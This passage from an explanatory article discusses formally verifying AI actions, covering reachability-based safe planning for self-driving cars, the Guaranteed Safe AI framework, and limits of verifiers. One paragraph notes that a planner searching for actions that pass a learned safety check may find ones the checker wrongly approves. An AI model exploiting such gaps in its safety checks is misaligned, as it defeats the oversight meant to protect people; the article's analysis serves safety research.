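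Obstacles are harder to handle in advance because nobody knows where they will be. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (2017) presents a method that computes offline all the positions a vehicle could reach with each manoeuvre. Every 0.5 seconds, it rules out the manoeuvres whose positions overlap an obstacle. If planning takes longer than 0.5 seconds, the vehicle must brake, and a safe braking path is always available. However, the 1,000 simulated trials did not test this rule, because the simulation paused the clock until planning finished.

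### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends this approach to advanced AI systems in general. The framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier must produce a proof certificate that others can audit.

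The proposal is that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, an action remains unapproved when the verifier times out, just as it does when L does not exceed T.

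Verification in this role is harder than checking the order of five scores because the verifier has to bound the consequences of an action, and any error in the world model can make the proof irrelevant. In the Munich drives, the model lacked right-of-way rules, which made it too pessimistic and led to 33 unnecessary rejections. If the model had instead left out something other drivers do, the verifier could have approved a dangerous plan, and no amount of verification time would have revealed the error.

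### Networks that are too large

The most common objection is that the method cannot scale to the most important systems. The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most a thousand neurons, while large language models have billions of parameters. The number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of unstable units, so faster hardware alone is unlikely to make models that large verifiable.

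The usual response is to verify the action rather than the large network. Pek and Althoff could safely use a planner that chose speeds and swerves at random because every plan had to pass a separate check. Similarly, a large network can propose actions while a much smaller component, or an explicit set of equations, checks whether they are safe.

This reply works when the consequences of an action are easier to model than the network that chose it, as with a car's path over the next five seconds. The consequences of advice to a patient or a change to a large computer program may be harder to model, because they depend on people or on other software that nobody has modelled. The main difficulty is then building the world model rather than analysing the network.

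### Properties that nobody can write as a margin

Some requirements have no agreed formula, so a verifier has no margin to bound. Examples include whether an answer is misleading, and even which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian.

One response is to replace the desired property with a narrower one that can be written as a formula and checked by a computer. For example, a car can't be guaranteed to avoid every collision, because another driver can always run into it. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, therefore aim for "legal safety", which essentially means that the car does not cause an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. This narrower property needs its own justification, because other drivers sometimes break the rules.

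Another reply is to train a second network to score how acceptable an action is and use its score as the margin. The verifier can then prove that the score stays above zero over a set of inputs. This rules out a low score caused by a small change in the input, but it does not show that the score is right. If the planner searches for actions that pass the check, it may also find actions that the second network wrongly scores as acceptable.

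Partial checks can still be worthwhile. A system that manages payments might have no formula for "acts in the customer's interest", but "never transfers more than the agreed limit" is easy to state and check. A proof that a transfer stays within the limit doesn't show that it is acceptable in other respects, so someone still has to judge those another way.
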